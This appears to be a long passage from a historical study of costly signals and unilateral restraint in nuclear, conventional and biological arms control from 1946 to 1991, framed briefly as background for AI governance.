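According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. The Soviet reading was largely correct as a description of the plan's terms, since the United States would have remained the only nuclear power throughout the transition, however long that took.

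The United States would have kept some of its advantage even after full disarmament, because its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to make one from scratch. He also warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might need only 12 months, and used this to argue for swift punishment. A Soviet reader could reasonably have concluded instead that the Americans would be the first to rearm if the agreement failed. Baruch's plan kept the idea of spreading plants around the world, but this would not have given other countries the same experience in making weapons.

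American motives are harder to establish than the terms. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have toughened the earlier scheme to make it look like his own work, to protect private industry, or to reduce the danger to the United States if Moscow cheated. They also mention the historian Shane Maddock, who describes an alternative view that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. The experts behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, however, seem to have believed that their scheme could work. A rival could therefore have found evidence of both sincerity and cynicism in Washington.

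How the Soviets read the plan may have had little effect, however. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch spoke, so the plan's terms can't have caused that decision. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. In November 1946 Molotov cabled Stalin to suggest adding an international control body, set up through the Security Council, to the Soviet proposals, so Moscow was willing to adjust its position, at least on paper. Soviet scientists kept working and tested a bomb in August 1949.

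Stalin's rejection of the 1946 American plan does not show whether he wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered or would have given it up in return for a fair deal. He would have rejected the plan in the first case, and probably in the second too.

Historians still argue about whether Stalin might have accepted a better version of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that its failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The two governments already distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up any real hope of agreement, and both it and Moscow were negotiating for propaganda purposes.

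The best argument that 1946 was a missed chance is that the United States had considered softer terms. In December 1945 American diplomats took to Moscow a plan that let the parties begin one stage of control before finishing the previous one. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report kept the American programme running at first, but it did not include all of Baruch's demands about punishment and the veto. Still, any effective plan would have required Stalin to let foreigners control the uranium and plants he needed for his own bomb, and it is hard to see why he would have agreed before he had one.

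The United States could have made a smaller gesture by halting bomb production during the talks, even for a few months. A pause would have put Washington at some risk, and Moscow could not easily have checked it, but it might have given Moscow something to judge besides a promise about the final stage. Instead, the American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

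Zaidi and Dafoe studied the early nuclear negotiations to draw lessons for powerful technologies such as AI, but they warn that the comparison is imperfect. A country gains less from each additional nuclear weapon once it can survive an attack and strike back. They see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI levels off. If they are right, a rival has even more reason to resist an agreement that leaves it behind in AI, because it could not settle for a small but sufficient capability. They also point out that the negotiations are only one case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

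### Kennedy's offer to Khrushchev

The Soviet Union had already broken the American nuclear monopoly when President John F. Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced talks on a test ban. He also promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech.

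This restraint was real but small. Kennedy could resume atmospheric tests if another country held one, and he had not stopped underground testing. (Mikhail Gorbachev tried a broader unilateral halt in 1985.) In Kydd's model, such a gesture would have a low weight, and a hostile government might make it too. It probably gave Moscow a reason to try negotiating rather than proof of what Kennedy wanted.

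In early July the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly offered a partial test ban. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, met him on 15 July, he withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections and refused to allow any. The envoys replied that they would prefer a ban on all tests but could accept one limited to the atmosphere, outer space and under water, without inspections, according to a second State Department note. Negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, their governments signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

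On 26 July Khrushchev told Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the best by any American president since Franklin Roosevelt. He said this after getting a treaty he liked, so it may not show that he had read the speech as goodwill. The treaty kept foreign inspectors out of his country and let him continue testing underground. It also required little trust in the Americans, because other countries can detect most tests above ground from a distance. Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War* reports that even when he welcomed the treaty in public, he warned that it did not end the arms race.

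Khrushchev also had a use for the treaty unrelated to American intentions. The Soviet Union and China had been allies, but by 1963 they were competing bitterly to lead world communism. On 15 July, the CIA reported to Kennedy in *The President's Intelligence Checklist* (1963) that Soviet and Chinese negotiators apparently could not even agree on how to end their separate talks in Moscow. Three days later, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the test ban so that China would stand alone. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, had told Harriman that if all the other countries joined, poorer ones, particularly in Africa, would put great pressure on Beijing.

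Harriman called this theory too nebulous to guide the negotiations. But if it was even partly right, Khrushchev could have signed without believing that Kennedy meant well.

### Beijing's complaint and Kennedy's instructions

On 31 July 1963 the Chinese government called the treaty a fraud. It said the three nuclear powers were trying to preserve their monopoly, since they could go on testing underground and making more weapons while the treaty restricted other countries. China proposed a world conference to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons. Like Gromyko's plan, this would have made the leading powers give up their arsenals without requiring the country that proposed it to give up anything it already had.

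China's leaders had no access to Kennedy's private discussions, but American documents released decades later show that he had indeed seen a test ban as a way to stop their nuclear programme. According to one record quoted in Burr and Richelson (2000), *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, he told the National Security Council, his main advisers on foreign policy and defence, on 22 January 1963 that the primary purpose of the treaty talks was "to halt or delay" China's development of an atomic capability.

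General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote a more cautious summary of the same remarks. In Taylor's *Memorandum for the Record*, Kennedy only hoped that a ban might restrain the Chinese, and thought it might be worthwhile if it could. He also said the ban would end if China began testing. The two records differ on how much Kennedy expected from a treaty, but in both, China was central to his thinking about it.

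Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to go further. The day after the meeting, Harriman wrote to him that Washington and Moscow together could compel China to stop its nuclear programme, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China accept a test ban, from diplomatic pressure to an attack with a nuclear weapon. They doubted force could guarantee compliance and thought any such action would work better with Soviet help. In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, tried to discuss China's programme with the Soviet ambassador, who refused.

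Kennedy nevertheless asked Harriman to raise the matter in Moscow. His instructions, which reached Harriman soon after he arrived on 14 July, were to stress that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all". Harriman was also to find out what Khrushchev thought about limiting or preventing China's nuclear development, and whether he would take action himself or accept American action.

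Khrushchev did not take up the idea. He said he could not agree to isolate China while France, an American ally, stayed outside the treaty. He also played down the danger, arguing that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb, because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson add that he could hardly have discussed action against another communist state, however bad relations between the Soviet Union and China were.

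American officials continued to explore using force without him. On 31 July, the day of Beijing's statement, a senior Pentagon official secretly asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack on China's nuclear facilities. In September, American officials discussed a possible commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the aircraft and said he wanted realistic plans.

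Bundy later dismissed such discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The Joint Chiefs did complete an attack plan in December 1963, but the documents do not show that Kennedy had decided to attack, or prove that he sought the treaty mainly because of China. The historian Gordon Chang argued that Kennedy had been trying to divide China from the Soviet Union since he took office and that the test ban was the result. Wang (2020) notes that later historians have revised this view.

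Beijing was therefore right that the treaty was partly aimed at it and favoured countries that had already done most of their atmospheric testing. It was also right to suspect Washington of seeking Soviet help against China's nuclear programme, but it went too far if it supposed that Moscow had agreed to use force. Khrushchev seems to have wanted to embarrass China, whereas Kennedy wanted to stop it from getting the bomb.

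The charge of fraud is weaker. The nuclear powers could go on testing underground because they had failed to agree on inspections, and the Americans and British had said they would prefer a complete ban. Khrushchev had earlier offered two or three inspections, which counts against the sceptical view that Washington and London knew Moscow would refuse the inspections they wanted. A complete ban would have ended American underground tests, but it would also have stopped China from testing at all if China had joined.

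Kennedy thought that a nuclear-armed China would weaken the American position in Asia and make the world more dangerous. His wish to keep the bomb from China therefore does not show that his concern about nuclear war was insincere.

### From the 1964 test to the treaties of the 1990s

China was closer to a bomb than the Americans realised. On 24 July 1963, the day before negotiators initialled the treaty, American intelligence analysts judged that China could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and probably would not until 1968 or 1969, according to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* (1963). They thought China might test a plutonium bomb sooner, but its uranium plant at Lanzhou was only months from producing enough uranium for a weapon.

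*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that by the autumn of 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack but were still interested in joint action with Moscow. The Soviets did not respond. China tested a uranium bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October. That day its government again called the 1963 treaty a fraud and promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

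The next agreement was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and prohibits most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. China had reason to see this treaty as aimed at it too. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said in late 1963 that Communist China accounted for 95% of American interest in such an agreement, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. Beijing denounced the treaty as discriminatory and stayed out for more than two decades.

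Yet the treaty also protected what China had gained by testing. It recognises as nuclear powers only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China could therefore keep its weapons when it joined in March 1992, while a country that first tested after the 1967 cutoff would have to give up its weapons to join. Beijing had attacked this division between nuclear powers and everyone else as unfair, but now benefited from it.

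China followed a similar course on testing. It held its last atmospheric test in 1980 and its last underground test on 29 July 1996, then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, that September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Each time, China accepted a limit after it had finished the work that the limit would have interrupted. Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to accept limits before it had finished such work.

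### Why Moscow signed and Beijing refused

Being behind the United States mattered most to a country's decision on a test ban when it still had important tests to do. In 1963 China was much further behind than the Soviet Union, which is the simplest explanation for why it refused the partial test ban treaty that the Soviet Union signed. But dozens of countries that were even further behind also signed, because most of them had no plans to test a weapon. China signed the complete ban in 1996 while still well behind, having carried out 45 tests compared with more than 1,000 by the United States.

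Hostility towards the United States doesn't explain who signed the 1963 treaty either, since its main adversary, the Soviet Union, signed and its ally France refused. France had tested its first bomb in February 1960 and wanted to keep developing its arsenal. Like China, it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992 and signed the complete test ban in 1996, after finishing its own tests. Britain was also far behind the United States, but it signed in 1963, when it already had hydrogen bombs and could draw on American help.

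What each country stood to lose fits these cases better. The Soviet Union could keep its arsenal and test underground. China, which could no longer count on Soviet technical help, would have had to cancel its planned first test or move it underground. France would have faced similar disruption to its programme, but less danger to its security.

Hostility still mattered, because it affected how much China would lose by giving up the bomb. Mao had authorised the nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. He thought another crisis there in 1958 and the arrival of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan confirmed his decision. Accepting the 1963 treaty would have left China vulnerable for longer to the country that had proposed it. An American promise to leave China's nuclear facilities alone might have reduced China's fear,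 but Kennedy's advisers were discussing how to destroy them.

This comparison cannot completely separate the causes. By the early 1990s China had a usable arsenal, but it also had better relations with Washington than in 1963 and more to gain from a good international reputation. France announced in June 1991 that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside it. Two months later China announced that it would join too. Its leaders may have wanted to avoid being isolated, the same pressure Khrushchev had apparently hoped to put on them in 1963.

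## Unilateral arms cuts between Moscow and Washington, 1955 to 1991

Between 1955 and 1991, the Soviet Union and the United States each cut their own forces without needing other countries to agree, unlike the American offers of 1946 and 1963. The country that held back was usually ahead in the weapons concerned, or its rival thought it was. In 1956, American officials attributed a Soviet cut of 1.2 million troops to cunning or economic trouble. In 1988, American officials thought Mikhail Gorbachev was probably sincere about a cut less than half that size. In 1991, he and President George H. W. Bush announced, eight days apart, that they would withdraw thousands of nuclear weapons without a treaty.

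### The Soviet troop cuts of 1955 and 1956

In August 1955 the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 640,000 men, and in May 1956 it announced a further cut of 1.2 million. Western governments feared a Soviet invasion of Europe and doubted that they could stop one without nuclear weapons. Soldiers were therefore the main Soviet advantage. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a study of nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, argues that giving them up should have counted as a costly signal.

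One obstacle was that nobody in the West knew how many soldiers the Soviet Union had. The Economist calculated that if all the Soviet figures were true, 500,000 to 700,000 men would be garrisoning everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok, according to Taiwan Today's *Foreign Press Opinion* (1956), a digest of editorials. Soviet records released decades later show that the cuts were real but had started earlier than Moscow said. The armed forces shrank from 5.4 million men when Stalin died in 1953 to 4.4 million by January 1956.

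President Dwight Eisenhower thought the Soviets were only copying his own policy, which was to save money on soldiers by relying on nuclear weapons. American intelligence expected the smaller Soviet army to fight better on a nuclear battlefield. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought Moscow was cutting troops because military spending had become too heavy a burden, because Soviet farms and factories needed workers, and because it wanted to encourage neutralism in West Germany, which was rearming. He also said he would rather have the Russians doing guard duty than making atomic bombs.

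The Americans identified some of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for the cuts but wrongly assumed that there were no others. He wanted more workers and money for the civilian economy, and he thought nuclear weapons had made large armies less useful. But labour shortages were not bad enough to force the cuts on him, according to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Bowen cites. Khrushchev also hoped to remove the West's main reason for hostility and to get disarmament talks moving, and he pushed the cuts through against opposition from the army and from rivals in the party.

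### How Dulles explained friendly acts

Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, examined how Dulles's wider beliefs shaped his picture of the Soviet Union. Ole Holsti, a political scientist then at Stanford, collected more than 400 of Dulles's public speeches, press conferences, statements and appearances before Congress. He reduced what Dulles had said about the Soviet Union to over 3,500 short assertions, such as "Soviet policy is hostile", and scored each one for direction and strength. "Is hostile" would score higher for hostility than "may be unfriendly". The scores fell on four scales:

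- whether Soviet policy was hostile or friendly
- whether the Soviet Union was strong or weak
- whether its policies were succeeding or failing
- whether it was good or bad in general

Holsti then averaged the scores by period and looked at which ones moved together. When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. Both correlations were above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between perceived hostility and his general opinion of the Soviet Union was close to zero, so friendlier behaviour did not make him think better of it.

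Dulles attributed the Soviet troop cuts to economic need, and he warned that the discharged men would go into an industrial system that concentrated on heavy industry and armaments. By this reasoning, the soldiers remained a threat even after leaving the army, because they could build bombs instead of invading Europe. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* calls such arguments self-sealing because the person making them can turn any objection into further support.

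The Soviets gained little even when they passed a test the Americans had set. In April 1953 Eisenhower said a peace treaty for Austria was one of the deeds that would show Soviet good intentions. The Soviet Union signed one in May 1955 and agreed to withdraw its troops, but his administration saw this as a manoeuvre to weaken the American position in Europe.

Some arithmetic shows why no number of friendly acts could have changed Dulles's mind. Suppose an official thinks the probability that the Soviet Union wants peace is 0.1. If he thinks a peaceful Soviet Union would be twice as likely as a hostile one to make a given cut, one cut raises this probability to 0.18, and four raise it to 0.64. If he thinks a hostile but struggling Soviet Union would be just as likely to make the cut as a peaceful one, the probability stays at 0.1 however many cuts it makes.

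Holsti's correlations alone do not prove that Dulles was biased, because a weak state does have more reason to be conciliatory. But Dulles seems to have treated conciliatory Soviet acts as evidence of weakness and then used that weakness to explain the acts. He would have done better to estimate Soviet strength from other evidence, such as harvests or missile production, before deciding what the cuts meant.

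Records of private meetings suggest that Dulles believed what he said publicly on this point. In November 1955 he told the National Security Council that the Soviets could not afford their military spending and might well cut it even without a disarmament agreement. His public statements may otherwise have been more rigid than his thinking, because he also had to persuade Congress and America's allies to keep paying for defence.

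Ullrich (2014), in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*, argues that Eisenhower and Dulles did change their view of the Soviet Union in 1956. This can be reconciled with Holsti, because Dulles attributed the change to the West's firmness. He could regard the Soviets as "less menacing" without trusting them more.

Khrushchev tried again in January 1960 with a cut of 1.2 million men, including 250,000 officers. This time American officials accepted that he meant to reassure them. Bowen thinks they did so because they could see that he was confronting his own generals. In Bowen's theory, a rival believes a gesture when the leader making it risks his own political position. The theory fits 1956 less well. Eisenhower's advisers were already discussing whether Khrushchev might lose power that year, but because of his attack on Stalin's record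 rather than the troop cuts.

The Americans believed that Khrushchev's 1960 troop cut was real, but it did not change their view of Soviet aims. That May, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. Khrushchev suspended the cut in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. American officials who had warned that the Soviet Union could easily reverse such cuts were right, although they had also given Khrushchev very little in return.

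### Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests

On 29 July 1985 Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for less than five months, announced that it would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985) reported that the halt would last until at least 1 January and that he had invited the United States to join it. The halt applied to underground tests, the only kind the 1963 test ban treaty still allowed either country. Kennedy's suspension that year had covered only atmospheric tests.

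The Reagan administration called the halt "a propaganda ploy" and said the Soviets had sped up their testing beforehand, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*. President Ronald Reagan argued that the United States still had to carry out tests the Soviets had already done, according to The Press' *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985). Much like China's complaint about the 1963 treaty, this argument treated the halt as a way to lock in an advantage, but it came from the country that had carried out the most tests.

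Moscow replied that it had broken off an unfinished programme and that the two countries had carried out about the same number of tests in 1985 before the halt. By standard tallies, the Soviet Union carried out 10 tests in 1985, compared with 27 in all of 1984. Its pace in 1985 was therefore not unusually fast, although it could still have rushed several tests in the last few weeks before the halt.

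Washington had a stronger case when it called the halt propaganda. Gorbachev had picked the date for its symbolism, and FBIS (1986), an American government analysis, judged that he had aimed a later extension mainly at Western critics of Reagan. The campaign had some success, as both houses of Congress passed resolutions in favour of a test ban. But a leader who sincerely wanted a ban would also have tried to win over the American public, so the publicity was weak evidence that the halt was a trick.

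The Soviet Union also gave up more the longer the halt lasted. Gorbachev extended it in January 1986, in March, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident that spring, and finally in August, by which time the United States had carried out 15 tests. FBIS noticed that he went to unusual lengths to justify the last extension to the Soviet public, and thought he might be under pressure to resume testing. A country can stop for five months after a busy round of tests and lose almost nothing, but a halt of a year and a half is harder to explain as a trick when the rival goes on testing throughout.

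Each government also rejected the other's offer of openness. Reagan invited Soviet observers to watch a test in Nevada, but Moscow did not accept, perhaps because a visit would have implied that American testing was legitimate. In December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that if both countries stopped testing, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve suspicions of cheating. The offer did not persuade Reagan to stop testing, though Time magazine reported that it got the administration's attention because the Soviets had refused for 25 years to let foreigners inspect their most sensitive military sites.

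The Soviet Union announced in December 1986 that it would resume nuclear testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February and carried out 23 tests that year. Gorbachev had therefore given up a good deal of testing time but not the ability to test, and the United States had gained no lasting advantage.

Some officials in Washington did have an idea of what would change their minds. Matlock (1986), in *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, wrote that a Soviet Union that really wanted peace would stop waging war in Afghanistan, start reducing its nuclear weapons and help improve the verification of nuclear tests. Over the next three years the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, began destroying a whole class of missiles and let American scientists measure an explosion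 at its main test site. Dulles's view did not allow for such a test of Soviet intentions, because he could have attributed each of these steps to weakness.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. Some officials in the Reagan administration dismissed the proposal as more propaganda, but Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz took it seriously, according to the National Security Archive.

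### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme meant to lead to a shield against nuclear missiles. The shield worried Moscow because the United States could strike first and then use it to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan said the Soviets had no reason to fear this because he would share the technology with them, but they did not believe his offer.

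He explained the idea in more detail in a letter to Gorbachev in July 1986. Both countries would limit themselves to research and testing for five years. Either could then propose to deploy a shield, but would have to offer a plan for sharing the benefits and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If they could not agree within two years, either could deploy a shield after giving six months' notice. The United States could therefore have deployed a shield without sharing it, provided it had first offered to.

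At their summit in Reykjavik that October, Gorbachev said he could not take the promise seriously when the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines. At the time, Washington and its allies ran a joint system of export controls to keep useful technology away from communist countries.

Reagan probably meant what he said, and he told Gorbachev that he would give up the project if he thought the benefits would not be shared. But Reagan gave up nothing by making the offer, because the technology did not exist. A later president and Congress would have had to keep the promise, and they would have had a strong reason to break it, since Soviet engineers who understood the shield could work out how to defeat it. Gorbachev could therefore believe Reagan was sincere and still reject the offer.

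An American agreement to keep missile defense research in the laboratory would have been easier to believe than Reagan's promise to share the technology, because it would have limited the United States immediately. Gorbachev asked for this at Reykjavik, and the summit ended without a deal when Reagan refused. Cooperation went ahead without that agreement. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defense before he would sign a separate treaty on medium-range missiles. He seems to have become less worried about a system that looked expensive and far from working, though he still did not believe the promise to share it.

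The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from each side watching. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call it a "hugely unequal" agreement for Moscow. The treaty met Yoder's standard for arms control as a signal, because Moscow accepted terms that favoured the other side.

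### The cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whether or not anyone else did the same. It would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Europe. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, as part of a withdrawal of 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks. (Bowen's figure of 240,000 for Eastern Europe seems to include troops in the western Soviet Union.) Gorbachev also promised to withdraw units trained to cross rivers under fire, which an army needs mainly for attacking.

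The announcement astonished American intelligence. The CIA had expected the Soviets to trade away their advantage in long negotiations. Douglas MacEachin, who ran Soviet analysis at the agency, told the Senate that if his office had predicted such a cut a week earlier, people would have said it was crazy. His analysts had struggled to get people to take even a possible cut of 50,000 to 60,000 men seriously.

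Some scholars of costly signals treat the speech as a turning point, and it suits Kydd's model well, as a concession too large for a hostile state to fake. American assessments, however, moved slowly over the following year:

| Date | American assessment or decision |
|---|---|
| December 1988 | Bush, the president-elect, tells Gorbachev that he needs time to review policy |
| January 1989 | Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, says Gorbachev is using a peace offensive to make trouble in the Western alliance |
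| May 1989 | Bush says that Moscow cannot simply declare a new relationship but has to earn it |
| September 1989 | A presidential directive asks for military changes that Moscow could reverse only at great cost |
| October 1989 | Intelligence analysts report that the withdrawals match the promise and will greatly reduce Soviet combat power in Eastern Europe |
| December 1989 | Bush meets Gorbachev at Malta and, in Bowen's account, begins to change his view of Soviet intentions |

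Scowcroft's remark in January resembled Dulles's views, but he and Bush mostly had a different concern. They accepted that Gorbachev meant what he had said in New York, and worried that he might not stay in power. A cut that angered the Soviet army was good evidence of his sincerity, but it gave his opponents a reason to remove him. Bowen concludes that a leader can take too little political risk to be believed, or so much that the rival expects him to be replaced soon. The worry was reasonable, since hardliners did try to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991.

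The Malta meeting may get too much credit for Bush's change of mind. In the weeks before it, communist governments fell in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet troops stationed there stayed in their barracks. The Soviet Union had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956, a few months after it announced its largest troop cut, and into Czechoslovakia in 1968. It gave up far more by letting allies go than by discharging conscripts, and a later Soviet leader could not easily have won those allies back.

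### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after the failed coup, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its land-based short-range missiles, roughly 2,000 weapons in all. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. It would take its bombers off alert, along with the long-range missiles that a treaty signed in July already required it to retire. Bush asked the Soviets to do the same but did not make the withdrawals depend on their answer.

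Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships and submarines, and take bombers and some 500 long-range missiles off alert. He also announced a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union broke up that December, Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, confirmed these promises and added to them.

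Of all the episodes between 1955 and 1991, Bush's cuts come closest to a leading power stopping first and a rival following. The United States was by then clearly the stronger power, and Moscow did not treat Bush's announcement as a trick or an attempt to preserve the American lead. But the United States gave up little. Its short-range missiles in Germany were meant to hit an invading army, and they had few sensible targets now that Germany was reunited and Soviet forces were leaving. Bush also had an urgent reason to act, because Soviet warheads were spread across republics that were about to become independent, and he wanted them gathered up while someone in Moscow could still give the order. Gorbachev wanted this too, so he had little need to question Bush's motives.

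Neither side could verify most of the promises. The initiatives included no inspections and no exchange of figures on tactical weapons stockpiles. Western governments could see that the weapons had left Eastern Europe, and the other republics had sent theirs back to Russia by the middle of 1992, but outsiders never confirmed how many warheads Russia destroyed. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Because the arrangement was informal, both leaders could act within days, but their successors had no way to settle the dispute.

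Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and again in 1991. After the first halt, the United States kept testing, and Reagan cited the Soviet threat as a reason. After the second, it held its last test in September 1992, and Congress then imposed a moratorium, which Bush reluctantly accepted. Gorbachev's two gestures were much the same, but by 1992 Congress no longer saw the threat Reagan had cited.

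### Why the readings changed

Gorbachev may have been more convincing than Khrushchev because he gave up more, because he got on better with American presidents, or because the Soviet Union was in decline. All three changed at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, though including the 1960 cut helps a little.

| Act | What Washington could check | Relations | Soviet position | American reading |
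|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troop cut, 1956 | Very little | Tense | Growing economy and nuclear forces | Weakness or a trick |
| Troop cut, 1960 | Little | Better until May | Growing economy, first long-range missiles | A real gesture from a state with unchanged aims |
| Test halt, 1985 | Large tests, by seismograph | Tense | Stagnating economy, strong forces | Propaganda |
| Troop and tank cut, 1988 | Withdrawals from Eastern Europe | Good under Reagan, cautious under Bush | Economy in trouble | Sincere but perhaps temporary |
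| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Removal of weapons but not their destruction | Close | Near collapse | Sincere and urgent |

The kind of sacrifice matters more than the number of soldiers, which cannot explain the change because Khrushchev gave up more than twice as many in 1956 as Gorbachev did in 1988. Khrushchev discharged men whom he could call up again, from an army whose size he kept secret. Gorbachev withdrew tanks from the places where an invasion would have started, after the INF Treaty had brought American inspectors into Soviet bases. Greater sacrifice does explain part of the change if it means giving up some ability to attack in a way the rival can see for itself.

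Personal relations between leaders explain only part of how each government read the other's cuts. Reagan had come to trust Gorbachev by 1988, but Bush, his vice president, ordered a fresh review of policy toward Moscow after succeeding him. Bowen finds little evidence that meetings between leaders independently affected how Americans read the 1988 cut. Reagan's trust also followed Soviet concessions, not just conversations with Gorbachev. Good relations probably mattered most in 1991, when the two governments had no time to negotiate a treaty and each was willing to act on the other's word.

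Soviet decline did the most to reduce the risk the Americans ran in trusting Moscow. If Eisenhower had trusted Khrushchev and been wrong, he would have faced a growing power that was about to acquire long-range missiles. Bush, by late 1989, would have been misjudging a country that was losing its allies and needed Western loans. The political scientist William Wohlforth, whom Bowen quotes, remarked on how many gestures Gorbachev had to make before the Americans felt sure of him, and how few the Americans had to make in return.

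Gorbachev's cuts did reflect economic weakness. He told the Politburo in 1988 that the country had to weigh its military security against its people's living conditions, and he knew that it could not both reform its economy and keep up an arms race. Holsti found that Dulles rigidly attributed Soviet restraint to weakness. That explanation was partly true of Gorbachev, and cooperation followed anyway. Perhaps it hardly matters whether a rival correctly identifies the reason for restraint.

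The objection has some force, and it weakens the argument from costly acts. In the earlier calculation, four cuts raised the probability an official assigned to Soviet goodwill from 0.1 to 0.64, but only if each cut was separate evidence. If a single economic crisis explains all four, the fourth adds little to the first. A sceptic in 1989 could accept that every Soviet withdrawal was real and still reasonably expect the Soviet Union to become dangerous again once its economy recovered.

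Economic weakness does not explain which policy a government chooses. The men who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991 faced the same economy and wanted to hold the Soviet empire together by force. Evangelista thought that neither Gorbachev nor Khrushchev was under enough pressure to make unilateral cuts unavoidable. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, argues that fear of a nuclear disaster was also an important motive for Gorbachev and the other new leaders. The most likely explanation is that decline made cuts attractive to any Soviet leader, and that Gorbachev made them so large and kept his army in its barracks in 1989 because of his own aims.

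How the Americans chose to respond to the weakness they saw also mattered. Dulles took it as proof that firmness was working, so he saw no reason to give Khrushchev anything in return. In October 1989, by contrast, Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, argued that the United States should reach agreements with Gorbachev while it could, because Gorbachev was in trouble and nobody could tell how long he would last.

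## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

A biological weapons programme is much harder to observe than Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks from Eastern Europe, because its laboratories can look like those that develop vaccines. President Richard Nixon renounced the American programme in 1969 without asking for anything in return, and the United States did end it. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, and Soviet officials told the people who worked on it that the Americans were doing the same.

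### What Nixon gave up

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence, such as work on vaccines. He kept chemical weapons but promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. Toxins are poisons that living things produce but are not themselves alive, so it was unclear whether they counted as biological or chemical weapons. Nixon renounced them too in February 1970.

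Nixon had asked Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to look into biological weapons. Kissinger consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard colleague who had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against them. The National Security Council then agreed overwhelmingly that the United States did not need the weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

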